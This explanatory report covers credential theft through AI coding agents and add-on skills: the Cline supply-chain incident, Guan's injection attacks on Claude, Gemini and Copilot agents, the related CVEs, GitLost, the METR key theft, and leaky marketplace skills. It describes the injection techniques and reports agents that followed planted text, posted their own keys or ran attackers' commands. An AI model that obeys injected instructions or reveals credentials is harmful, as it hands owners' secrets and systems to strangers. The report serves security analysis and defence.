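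It sent that message because someone had used the token that morning. At 11:26 UTC, or 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program appeared on npm. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw on the user's computer.

The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. It had come from a user account instead of Cline's usual automated pipeline and lacked the cryptographic proof of origin attached to earlier releases (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Cline published a clean version at 19:23 UTC and deprecated the altered one seven minutes later, about eight hours after its release. Cline had already adopted short-lived publishing credentials but had apparently not configured npm to stop accepting the older, long-lived kind (Plate, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack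 targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*).

Likhith puts the number of downloads at roughly 4,000. That is close to Cline's average of about 4,650 per eight hours, based on Plate's total of 418,545 for the 30 days to February 17. So the altered version seems to have reached whoever installed or updated Cline that day. Fewer people were probably affected than there were downloads, because automated build systems download packages too. Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations, according to The Hacker News (2026).

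### What Cline states and what Bargury reconstructed

Cline's post-mortem is detailed about the faulty set-up, the failed rotation and the altered release, but vague about the theft itself. It explains what an attacker "could" do with an issue title and the cache, and attributes the release to "a third party", without identifying an issue, an account or the date the token was taken. The evidence linking issue 8904 to the token comes from Bargury's reconstruction and Khan's observations.

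| Question | Cline's post-mortem | Bargury's reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did the attacker get in? | An issue title could have made Claude run code | Through the title of issue 8904 |
| When? | No date given | January 28 |
| Who took the token? | Not identified | The account glthub-actions |
| Who published version 2.3.0? | A third party | Probably the same account |
| Why? | No motive given, but the payload was benign | Probably to demonstrate the flaw |

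Bargury did much of his investigation with Raptor, a tool that applies Claude Code to security investigations. He says in *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* that Raptor found the account, the issue and the malicious code within five minutes, but it also made serious mistakes. An early draft of its report named Khan, with medium confidence, as the suspected operator of the attacking account. The draft also listed a server from Khan's experiments as the place where the attacker received stolen data, an error that was corrected only after Bargury asked about it. Khan told Bargury which test accounts were his and denied owning the attacking one. In a later update to his own article, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan stressed that he had tested only on a copy of Cline's repository.

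mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a record of Bargury's session with the tool, gives separate confidence ratings after these corrections. Confidence is high that glthub-actions opened the issue, medium that the attacker learned of the flaw from Khan's test repository, and low that the same account published version 2.3.0, because no direct evidence connects them. Bargury's report, published the next day, combines all three claims in a single statement of high confidence. The separate ratings fit the evidence better.

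The evidence about Khan's repository may deserve more than a medium rating. Khan had tested injected titles on January 2 in a copy of Cline's project, and he confirmed to Bargury that this copy "was public until recently." The title of issue 8904 used the same invented package name as Khan's tests, and two people are unlikely to have made up that name independently. The attacker could still have found the flaw without Khan and borrowed only his wording, since the security company Aikido had already published research on the same mistake in other projects' workflows.

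The publisher of the altered release is much harder to identify. The person who opened the issue could have kept the token for three weeks or passed it to someone else. The sender of the anonymous email claimed to have working credentials on February 10, but no public evidence ties that person to glthub-actions.

Bargury believes that the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. The altered release did little damage, and he found that the same account had tried to break into a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic a day earlier. However, BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) lists three accounts that attacked the New Relic repository on January 27 (glthub-actions is not among them), and links one of them to a real attack a month later on Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Practicing on that repository is therefore not evidence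 of good intentions. A bug hunter might have sent the anonymous warning to get Cline to revoke the token, but would be less likely to install unrequested software on strangers' computers a week later.

### Low impact, high severity

Cline rated the incident's severity "low" in its security advisory, which OSV's database reproduces as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). The post-mortem also calls the impact on users low, because the payload was benign, the exposure was short and only the command-line program was affected. Bargury objected that the severity "is as high as it gets," though the draft report in his transcript rated the flaw as high severity and the actual harm as low. He and Cline largely agree about the harm but disagree about whether a severity rating should describe what an attacker did or could have done.

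The evidence supports Cline's account of the harm. Plate also judged the impact to be low and said the attack had "more the character of a prank". The altered package installed OpenClaw but did not start its gateway, so the agent would have sat unused on most machines. Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it can run permanently in the background with access to the user's keys, and because older versions had a critical flaw. But the background service was not running, and the package installed the newest version, while the flaw affected only versions before 2026.1.29. Plate saw no need for users to rotate their credentials, whereas Snyk, which discloses a security partnership with Cline, recommended rotating any that were accessible on an affected machine. Plate's advice follows from what the package did, but Snyk's is more careful for anyone who went on to run OpenClaw.

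"Low" is hard to defend as a description of the security failure. The attacker chose a benign payload, but could have used the same token to publish a program that copied every key on a developer's computer. Developers would have downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline reacted.

The exposure lasted longer than the eight hours the altered release was available. The vulnerable agent ran for 50 days, and the npm token still worked 20 days after issue 8904. The tokens for the editor extension were also exposed until February 9. That extension had about 5 million installations, and editors can install updates to it automatically, so a malicious version could have spread much further than the command-line program did.

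Cline looked for signs of exploitation by checking the releases on all four of its distribution channels from December 21 to February 17 against its source code or its records of authorized builds. It found no unauthorized version apart from 2.3.0. This is good evidence that nobody published a malicious extension.

The advisory says that someone used a compromised token and that the unwanted package was harmless. It does not explain how the attacker got the token or mention the AI agent.

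## GitHub coding agents that revealed their own keys

The person who attacked Cline wanted publishing tokens, which the issue-sorting agent did not hold. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that an outsider could also get similar agents to publish the keys they did hold. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) reports successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan found the flaw in Anthropic's product first, then tested the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. All three attacks were demonstrations, which the researchers reported to the vendors before publishing.

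The agents run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated workflows, and read issues and pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and anyone with an account can submit one to a public project.

### What went in and what came out

| Agent | Outsider's text in the prompt | Secrets revealed | Where they appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log |
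| Gemini CLI Action | The title of an issue and comments on it | A Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue |
| Copilot Agent | A hidden passage in the body of an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens and a token for the Copilot service | A file committed to a new pull request |

Claude Code Security Review asks Claude to check a pull request for security flaws. Like Cline's workflow, it pasted a title written by a stranger directly into Claude's instructions. It didn't limit which tools Claude could use, and Claude's process inherited all of the job's environment variables, including the Anthropic key. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to run commands and present the output as a security finding. The software then posted Claude's findings as a comment, as it does after any review, so Claude didn't need a separate tool call to send the key out. The output also went into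 the job's log, which maintainers rarely read. The Anthropic key would stay useful for longer than the other secret, the job's GitHub token, which expires when the job ends.

Google's action puts an issue's title, body and comments into Gemini's prompt. The researchers opened an issue with an injected title, then added increasingly forceful comments. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that they overrode Gemini's safety instructions by adding a fake section of trusted content after the genuine text. Gemini then posted its own API key publicly. A likely explanation is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, in which a model identifies the source of text largely by how it sounds.

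Copilot Agent writes code and opens pull requests, but only after someone assigns it an issue. The researchers put their instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but the agent still receives. The person assigning the issue saw only a harmless request for debugging. While the agent ran, GitHub filtered environment variables, scanned for secrets and used a network firewall, but these protections did not prevent the leak.

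Guan contrasts these attacks with instructions planted in a web page, which have no effect until a user asks an agent to read it. Opening an issue or a pull request can start the job by itself, so the attacker does not have to wait for a user. Copilot is a partial exception because a person has to assign it the issue.

By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs started by a pull request from an outside copy of a project. In the Claude attack, an outsider could therefore steal the key only from projects that had chosen to give those jobs access. Guan says such projects exist but does not estimate how many. The default does not apply to issues, so it would not have protected a project that used Gemini to answer issues from strangers.

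### GitHub as the way out

These attacks needed nothing outside GitHub. The attacker posted instructions on a project's page and collected the keys by reading the same project's comments, logs or code. Thieves normally send stolen data to a server or mailbox elsewhere, so defenders can look for traffic to unfamiliar addresses, but these attacks produced none. Guan named the technique "Comment and Control", a play on "command and control", the security term for the system an attacker uses to direct hijacked machines.

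The keys leaked through GitHub because the agents need to post comments or submit code there to do their jobs. On a public project, anyone can read what they write. Owners therefore have to limit the secrets these agents can access or the outside text they read.

According to Lyons, an attacker who has obtained the keys can then hide the attack by changing the pull request's title back to something dull such as "fix typo", closing the pull request and deleting the agent's message. The account that attacked Cline similarly renamed issue 8904 "user error".

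### Three bounties and no public warning

Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive and reward reports of security flaws. His first report showed only that an outsider could make Claude run a harmless command, according to Lyons. Anthropic asked whether the method could also obtain something more sensitive, such as a GitHub token or an Anthropic API key, and Guan demonstrated that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100.

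Google accepted the Gemini report and paid $1,337. GitHub at first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that its staff could not reproduce. Guan responded with evidence from the agent's code that GitHub had designed the agent to prevent such leaks. GitHub then reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. The smallest bounty went to a flaw that its vendor rated critical, so the payments are not a reliable measure of severity.

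The vendors' fixes were narrow:

- **Anthropic** blocked one program that Guan had used to find the keys. It told him that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and added a warning to its documentation.
- **Google** added more safety instructions to Gemini's prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged, as Guan told SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.
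- **GitHub** described the leak as a known architectural limitation and said it was "actively exploring ways to further restrict this."

Guan objects that none of this changes what the agents can reach. He recommends allowing only the tools and secrets that a job needs, since blocking tools one at a time will always miss some. For instance, an agent that summarizes issues does not need a token that can change code. He did not attempt a full bypass after Anthropic's fix, so his claim that the attack on Claude would still work in principle is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the reviewer kept its broad access. Google's extra instructions seem to be the weakest of the changes, since the OpenClaw agent obeyed "Dan" despite its stricter instructions.

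Anthropic instead tries to keep strangers' text away from the agent. Its documentation warns people to use the action only on pull requests they trust, and recommends that a maintainer approve each outside contribution before the job runs. Approval would have stopped Guan's attack if the maintainer had read the title. But untrusted code most needs a security review, so the warning rules out much of what a project might want the tool for. Approval can also miss hidden instructions, as in the Copilot case, where the person who assigned the issue could not see them.

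When Guan published his findings on April 15, 2026, none of the vendors had issued a public advisory or a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* also reports this. Vendors are generally free not to issue a CVE. Guan told Lyons that he knew of users whose settings kept them on a vulnerable version and who might never learn of the danger without an advisory. None of the three companies answered her questions.

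This is the strongest part of Guan's criticism, because Anthropic changed its code in response to the report and users of older versions did not have that change. The criticism stands even though a company can reasonably argue that prompt injection is a general weakness of language models that no single patch will cure.

### Another leak in Claude Code's workflow

On April 29, two weeks after Guan's article, Microsoft's security researchers told Anthropic about a separate flaw in Claude Code Action, a more general tool that runs Claude Code in GitHub workflows. According to Microsoft (2026), Anthropic had designed the action to run Claude's shell commands in an isolated environment, with the secrets removed, when people without permission to change a project could start the job. But Claude's file-reading tool ran outside that environment, where the Anthropic key was still present.

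In a lab test with the protection switched on, Microsoft injected text that got Claude to read and print the key. The text also bypassed Claude's safeguards against revealing credentials and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets. An attacker could then obtain the key through a web request, a comment or the job's log, depending on the project's workflow settings. On a public project, the attacker can check these settings in advance because the workflow file is also public.

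Anthropic fixed the flaw on May 5, six days after the report, by blocking the file reader from the relevant system files. An AI model that tested the action from the outside for an hour had found nothing useful, and the researchers found the flaw only after giving a model the code and directing its search.

Microsoft recommends that an AI workflow never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. This closely resembles Willison's rule, but it also covers an agent that does damage without sending anything out. If a project must give an agent a key, Microsoft suggests a separate key for each workflow, with the fewest possible permissions, and alerts for unusual use.

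### Two flaws that received CVEs

Elad Meged, a researcher at the security company Novee, demonstrated attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged had taken secrets from the vendors' own repositories, which used the agents' default configurations. The attacks therefore do not depend on unusually careless settings, a question Guan's work left open. The repositories were live, but Meged reported the findings to Anthropic and Google through their bounty programs, so this report counts them as demonstrations.

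Meged argues that these agents accept something an outsider has influenced as safe at one stage, then pass it to a component with more power. In its analysis, quoted by SecurityBrief US, Anthropic said that "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets" were at risk. Google listed "supply chain compromises", in which an attacker tampers with software that other people then install. All three vendors released mitigations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*.

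The two CVEs connected with this work date from June, before the conference.

**CVE-2026-12537** concerns Gemini CLI, the command-line agent inside Google's action. *Gemini CLI* (2026), Google's own account in the GitHub Advisory Database, describes two weaknesses. When the agent ran unattended, as it does in an automated workflow, it trusted whatever folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. If the job was reviewing a stranger's pull request, that folder contained the stranger's files, and a malicious settings file could run commands on the machine. According to a Novee report quoted by The Hacker News, this happened before the agent's protective sandbox started. This route was not prompt injection, because it did not depend on manipulating the model.

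The second weakness did involve prompt injection. Google recommended that workflows handling strangers' issues allow the agent only a short list of harmless commands. But in a mode that skips approval requests, Gemini CLI ignored the details of that list, so allowing one harmless command allowed any command. Pillar Security, which Google credits alongside Meged, found a way to take control of Google's own Gemini CLI repository, starting from a public issue. Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* reports that an attacker could have used it to tamper with the software itself, as the thief did to Cline.

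Google published its advisory on April 24 with the maximum severity rating of 10. The new version loads settings only from folders that the owner has marked as trusted and enforces the list of allowed commands. Google warned that this would break some existing workflows and told users to review theirs. Its action installs the latest version of Gemini CLI by default, so most users should have received the fix automatically. Those who had chosen a specific version needed to upgrade.

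Google published a CVE for the advisory on June 24, two months after the advisory itself, according to Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). The CVE's description covers only the malicious settings file, so anyone who searched the CVE catalogue for prompt injection in Gemini CLI would miss the second weakness, which Google had described publicly in April.

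**CVE-2026-54316** is a vulnerability in Claude Code that could let an attacker steal data. The agent normally needs permission to fetch a web page, but Anthropic had pre-approved every address on Hugging Face's site, including pages that any member can create. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official catalogue entry, injected text could direct Claude to fetch files from an attacker's pages there. Hugging Face counts each fetch as a download, so an attacker could encode stolen data in the pattern of downloads and recover it from the counts. Guan's attacks also sent data out through a site that the agent had good reason to use.

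Wiz reports that Novee disclosed this flaw through HackerOne and that Anthropic published its advisory on June 13. The CVE followed on June 23, with a medium severity score of 6.0. According to the entry, an attacker first had to get text into Claude's context to use the flaw. The fix, in version 2.1.163, blocks the route for leaking data but doesn't make Claude better at recognizing injected instructions.

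The flaw rated 6.0 has a CVE, but the one Anthropic had rated 9.4 had none when Guan published. The scores may come from different versions of the rating system, but the gap is wide enough to show that a flaw without a CVE isn't necessarily minor.

### GitLost, where the agent kept its keys

Microsoft had pointed readers to GitHub Agentic Workflows as a model of safer design. The product lets people describe an automated job in ordinary language for an AI agent to carry out. GitHub built it with prompt injection in mind, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*. Its guidance calls for limiting the agent's direct access to secrets and running sensitive write operations in separate jobs.

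Noma Labs used this product in the July 2026 demonstration mentioned earlier, in which an agent posted a private file but revealed no credential. The researchers named the attack GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the job started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and had permission to read the organization's other repositories, public and private.

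Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from the head of sales. The agent fetched introductory files from a public and a private repository and posted their contents as a public comment. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that GitHub's safeguards blocked some versions of the request, and that the researchers varied the wording until one got through. Noma says the attacker needed no coding skills or credentials and only had to open an issue and wait.

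Keeping keys away from the agent would have prevented Guan's attacks but not this one, because the agent carried out the attacker's request using the access its owner had configured. The attack involved no suspicious login, but the attacker could get only what the agent could read and post, and would have needed to ask again for another file.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no code fix and that GitHub had not documented it. Expert Insights puts more of the blame on the workflow's excessive permissions. That diagnosis seems more useful, because an owner can stop this leak by letting the agent read only the repository it serves, even if the model is easily fooled.

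### Evidence of criminal use

The published accounts of these flaws contain no case of a criminal using one to steal a credential, but the evidence is uneven. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) found no confirmed exploitation of GitLost as of September. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation for the Claude Code flaw, but only 31 minutes after the CVE appeared, which left little time for anyone to report an attack.

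The evidence for the Gemini CLI flaw covers a longer period. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial center, carried a security alert on June 29 that mentioned no active exploitation. By August, CISA had not added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, according to OpenCVE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). Guan's three attacks had no CVEs at publication, so these catalogues had no entries for recording their use.

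People are trying similar attacks. Microsoft began its research after seeing hidden instructions in public repositories that used AI agents from several vendors. In one case, someone working in a copy of a large documentation project disguised an attack as a feature request. The agent inserted hidden code into a documentation page and proposed the change. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the hidden code on the published page would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes this person was testing which instructions worked before either disclosing or exploiting them, so the intent is unclear.

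In November 2026, the developer account rulestack counted 61 repositories targeted with such commands in *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI*. The count covers attempts and does not establish that anyone lost a key. The closest confirmed theft is still that of Cline's token, although it was taken from a job without an AI agent.

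## The METR key, which an attacker asked an agent to reveal

In March 2026 an outsider took a working key from an AI agent without using injected text. The victim was METR, a nonprofit that tests what new AI models can do and how risky they are. METR (2026) disclosed the theft in *Update on Security at METR*. The theft counts as confirmed because METR traced the misuse to a single server and its outside security consultant, Calif, validated the findings.

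### A login that switched itself off

A METR researcher ran agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and controlled them through a web page. The researcher had deliberately put the page on the public internet, behind a Google login. The server held an API key for the account that METR uses for publicly available models.

The control page was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model had written the software with little human checking. Its login could fail open, letting everyone in when something went wrong. The researcher would soon have noticed being locked out, but this failure was silent, and the page probably looked the same as ever. For several days, anyone who found the address could use the agents.

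METR sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity. Keys for public models belong to the second-lowest, where METR keeps restrictions light so that researchers can work easily. The researcher had no access to the two highest levels, which cover unreleased models and AI companies' confidential information. This separation worked, since the thief got only models that anyone can pay to use. But METR ranks a key by how secret the things it opens are, and a low-sensitivity key can still be worth a lot of money to a thief.

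### How the attacker probably found the page

METR suspects that the attacker searched public records of new websites for names that suggested language models or agents. A website needs a certificate to offer an encrypted connection, and the organizations that issue certificates record them in public logs, a system called *certificate transparency*. Google introduced this system in 2013, after a break-in at one issuer had produced false certificates for Google's own site. Website owners can use the logs to spot certificates they never requested, but anyone can also use them to find new websites whose owners have told nobody about them.

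APNIC's *Certifiably vulnerable* (2023) describes an experiment on whether logging a site's certificate attracts visitors. The researchers set up websites with random names and logged the certificates of only half. The logged sites received noticeably more traffic. The difference was clearest on IPv6, the newer internet address system, which has too many addresses to scan one by one. The logged sites received more than 2,700 packets there, while the others received none.

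For *Uninvited Guests*, Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis created 4,657 certificates for unguessable addresses over ten weeks in 2021 and 2022. The first request arrived an average of 5.9 minutes after a certificate was created, and sometimes after only 12 seconds. Many of these early requests were probably harmless, since search engines and security companies also watch the certificate logs, but the researchers identified 105 malicious campaigns.

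METR's explanation is therefore plausible, though there is less support for the part about agent-related names. In Kondracki and colleagues' data, the programs that selected sites by name mostly looked for famous brands, and probably belonged to companies searching for phishing sites. Malicious visitors tended to try sites with all kinds of names. The study predates the current demand for model keys, so attackers may have become more selective, but a name unrelated to agents might not have protected the researcher's page.

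The software engineer Tumbleson (2026) describes a similar theft that did not involve an agent. A developer briefly exposed a site on a local computer to the internet for a test, which created a certificate and a public record of that certificate. An attacker watching these records worked out what software the site ran and took a secret within a few requests. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* advises owners to treat any AI tool left on the internet without a login as already compromised.

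### A direct request to an agent that could read its key

The attacker asked one of the researcher's agents for the API key to its model provider, and the agent revealed it. The attacker made the request directly, without hiding instructions in an email or web page. The control page was meant to pass the owner's instructions to the agent, but because the login was off, it also passed on the attacker's.

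Training a model to rank a user's message above text from a web page would not have helped, because this request came in as a user's message. "Dan" wrote to the Varonis agent from an outside email address, which the agent could have checked, but METR mentions no such clue. Kirk and Daly also got their Gmail token by asking an agent for it, and the METR theft shows that this works for a real attacker too.

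A more cautious model might have refused to reveal the API key, but that might not have protected it for long, because the attacker also added an SSH key to the server. An SSH server keeps a list of the keys it accepts, so someone who adds their own can log in later without using the web page. METR does not explain how the attacker added the SSH key, but most likely the agent could run commands on the server and did so when asked. If so, the attacker could have logged in to the server and looked for the API key there, even if the agent had refused to reveal it.

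The model did not need to see this key, but an agent that can open files or run commands on the same machine can often find it. Anyone who can instruct the agent can then ask for the key. On the researcher's server, the login was the main protection for the key, and it had failed.

Kenney and colleagues test a design that removes this weakness. The agent names the service it wants to use, and a separate trusted component adds the credential after the request has left the agent's environment. The component adds each credential only to requests for the service it belongs to. In one test, a program used a GitHub account, although the researchers found no credential in its environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request it had prepared. Three outside websites that send back whatever they receive also got no credential. All 16 checks of this kind had the expected result, but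 that is a small number, especially since the researchers' own company makes the product. The checks covered keys for outside services, not the key for the agent's own model.

With such a design, the attacker could still have used METR's credits by giving the agents work. But the attacker would have had no key to copy to another computer, and shutting down the server would have ended the misuse.

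METR already protected model access on its own systems in a somewhat similar way. A month before the theft, METR (2026) described its controls in *How We Protect Confidential Information*. Staff had to sign in to a private network to reach the models, and an internal proxy, a program that relays requests, checked that each request was authorized. Most services accepted logins only from approved devices. The personal server was outside METR's infrastructure, and the key on it gave access to the models from any computer.

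### Three weeks of use and $600,000 in credits

The thief used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. The page was open for several days, so the thief kept using the key long after the page closed.

The model's developer had given METR the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that the $600,000 is the credits' commercial value, not money METR lost. The developer bore the cost of running the models, which may have been well below the list price.

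Paying customers have received bills of this size. Security companies call the theft of access to language models *LLMjacking*. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that it has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills and that model credentials are in demand on underground markets. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the cost to some businesses at up to $1 million. METR does not say whether the thief resold the access or used it privately.

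### Why METR did not notice

METR gives three reasons:

- **Heavy use was normal.** Its evaluations consume large numbers of tokens. Staff were also used to odd error messages, including notices that they had exceeded a rate limit, the maximum number of requests a provider accepts in a given time. Many of these notices were spurious.
- **The dashboard was incomplete.** METR's internal page for tracking usage did not show all users when the provider was turning requests away for exceeding the limit.
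- **There was no bill and no cap.** METR was not paying for the tokens, so cost did not hold down usage, and at the time it had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

The first two reasons probably made each other worse. If a thief and METR's researchers share an allowance, heavy use by the thief can cause the provider to reject the researchers' requests. A sudden rise in rejections would be a useful warning, but METR's staff had learned to ignore rejections, and many could not see the overall pattern.

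Because METR's credits were free, it also had no invoice that could have alerted it to the theft. Staff discovered the theft only when they recognized that a large increase in usage did not come from any evaluation.

According to its February post, METR collected logs from most of its platforms in one system, which looked for signs of compromised accounts and escalated alerts that nobody had resolved within 12 hours. But the thief was using a valid key, and heavy use of a valid key looks like ordinary work at an organization that runs huge experiments.

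### The response and the changes

After METR traced the usage to the personal server, it revoked all of the researcher's access and shut the server down, keeping a copy of its disk for investigation. It replaced every credential on the server, copied and wiped the researcher's laptop, and alerted the AI company whose models the thief had used. Calif did its own search for further damage. METR's investigators, who used AI agents for part of the work, found no compromise beyond the one API key.

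If a researcher had fixed the login and put a new API key on the same server, the attacker could still have used their own SSH key to get in and take the new API key.

METR then clarified its rules on keeping its credentials or data on outside devices, and introduced a formal security review for researchers who want to put an application online. It expanded its monitoring, worked to remove false alarms, and added spending alerts to keys where possible. An alert is weaker than a cap because someone has to act on it, but it would address the failure that allowed the theft to continue for three weeks. METR also hired a security lead, began monitoring for unusual key use, and shortened the lifetime of its credentials.

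These changes reduce the chance that a key will end up on an unreviewed server and make METR more likely to notice if someone steals one. METR lists no change that would stop an agent from reading its own key. That matters less if researchers follow the new rules, but the same mistake could recur wherever an agent runs on the machine that holds its key.

Some of the changes followed a second attack. In May, METR received a tip that hackers, apparently after money, were targeting it and might want access to advanced AI models. The hackers used agents to look for weaknesses, scanned newly deployed services and tried to phish staff. METR found no evidence that they obtained any private data. The scanning resembles the method METR suspects was used in March, but METR does not connect the two attacks. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026)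 notes that no known group has been linked to either.

### What the account omits and why it is still valuable

METR does not name the model, its developer or the agent framework. It does not quote the attacker's request or say whether the agent refused at first, so we can't tell from this theft how easily any particular model gives up a key. METR also gives no exact dates. The attacker presumably found the page and got the key during the several days it was open, but METR does not say whether getting the key took minutes or days after the attacker found the page.

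METR published its account on August 31, about five months after the theft, and does not explain the delay. The affected AI company had known about the theft since METR responded to the incident. Several companies METR works with saw the post before publication, and METR says it made minor wording changes in response. METR's list of updates shows no follow-up on the theft through early November.

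The report is still unusually good evidence, because much of it is embarrassing to METR. AI companies trust METR with unreleased models, and it had to admit that a thief had used one of its keys for three weeks without anyone noticing. Kukuy's screenshot advertised his company's product, whereas METR had little to gain from inventing a broken login or a missing spending limit. METR's assurance that nobody reached sensitive information deserves more caution, because it serves METR's interest and rests on investigations by METR and a consultant it pays.

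METR states as fact that the attacker asked an agent for the key, but offers the search of certificate records only as a likely explanation.

The attacker's direct request is the detail that other victims' accounts are most likely to leave out. A model provider sees only many requests made with a valid key, and an invoice shows only the cost. Evidence that an agent revealed the key in an answer would normally be on the server where the agent ran. If METR had just replaced the key and deleted the server, this theft would probably have looked like any other API key leak.

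## Add-on skills that leak or steal credentials

An agent's owner installs its skills, so a skill's developer doesn't need to find an unprotected page, as the METR attacker had to before asking the agent for its key. Some skills leak credentials because their developers were careless, and others are written to steal them.

### What the owner installs

A skill is a folder built around a file named SKILL.md, which contains a short description and written instructions for the model. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and resources such as templates. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent uses the description to decide when a skill is relevant. The framework then puts the instructions into the context window, and the model follows them, running the scripts when needed. The scripts have the same access as the agent's owner,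 so a weather skill can read the files that hold the owner's keys.

Reviewing only the instructions or only the scripts can miss a theft. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a skill for editing presentations tells the agent to run a backup script after every edit. The instruction looks routine, and the script merely uploads whatever file it receives, as many legitimate scripts do. Together they send the user's finished presentation to a stranger's server. (The skill comes from a public repository of prompt-injection examples, so it was probably a demonstration.)

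### A search through 17,022 skills

The most detailed evidence on careless skills comes from Chen and colleagues. They recorded everything on SkillsMP, a large skill marketplace, on February 12, 2026, and drew a random tenth of its 170,226 skills. They looked for any credential that reached a recipient or channel that the skill's stated purpose neither declared nor required. The search had three stages:

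1. **Static search.** Keywords, such as the characters with which common API keys begin, flagged about half of the 17,022 skills. A closer analysis of the text and code left 3,156 in which a credential seemed to be handled unsafely, for example by going into a log or a web request.
2. **Sandbox runs.** The researchers ran these skills with Claude Code in isolated environments that contained fake credentials, each marked so that they could trace a leak to one skill. Every skill got three runs with an ordinary task and three with hostile instructions planted in the content it processed. To stay in the study, a skill had to show signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run, and 1,427 did.
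3. **Manual review.** Three researchers compared what each skill did with what it was supposed to do. They cleared 907 skills, which had sent a credential somewhere for a declared and necessary purpose.

Of the 520 affected skills, the reviewers judged 437 careless and 83 malicious. For 76.3% of them all, detecting the leak required reading the instructions and the code together.

The 520 skills had 1,708 separate issues, 1,371 of them in the careless skills. Because one skill can have many issues, shares of issues and shares of skills differ:

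| Careless practice | Issues | Share of careless issues | Skills | Share of careless skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printing a credential in logs or other output | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 | 80.5% |
| Writing a credential into the code or documentation | 249 | 18.2% | 107 | 24.5% |
| Passing a credential in a command line or web address | 110 | 8.0% | 77 | 17.6% |
| Leaving a credential in temporary files or command history | 5 | 0.4% | 5 | 1.1% |

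The study's best-known figure, 73.5%, is easy to misread. It is the share of careless issues that involve printed credentials. Printed credentials account for 59% of all 1,708 issues, and the 352 skills that print them make up about 2% of the sample.

AI coding tools appeared in the project histories of about 72% of the cases where a developer had written a credential into a skill. Chen and colleagues suggest that these tools spread the practice. Testing this would require the same figure for skills without such credentials, since developers may use AI tools for most skills regardless.

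The malicious skills had 337 issues. More than half were ways to take control of the computer, and another third were attempts to disguise code. Only 40 fell into the two categories for stealing credentials or other data, but an attacker who controls the computer can also take credentials.

### From a debug message to an ordinary question

Developers often have a program print its internal values while they look for a fault. In an ordinary program, a printed key usually ends up on the developer's own screen or in a log. In a skill, it goes to the model. Chen and colleagues found an example in a skill for Google Workspace:

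1. The agent runs the skill's script, which signs in to Google and receives an access token. It also receives a refresh token, which can be exchanged for new access tokens later.
2. A leftover debugging line prints both tokens.
3. The framework adds the script's output, including the tokens, to the context window.
4. Someone asks the agent to show the tokens in the output, and the model can copy them into its answer.

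The last step, asking for the tokens, requires no technical skill. If the owner asks, the leak does little harm beyond putting the tokens in another saved conversation. It is theft if the request comes from a stranger, as it did at METR, or from hidden instructions. The researchers confirmed this leak in their sandbox with an indirect prompt injection.

One recommendation is for frameworks to remove anything that looks like a credential from a script's output before the model receives it. One change to a framework would protect users of thousands of carelessly written skills. It would work best for API keys with a recognizable format and could easily miss an ordinary password.

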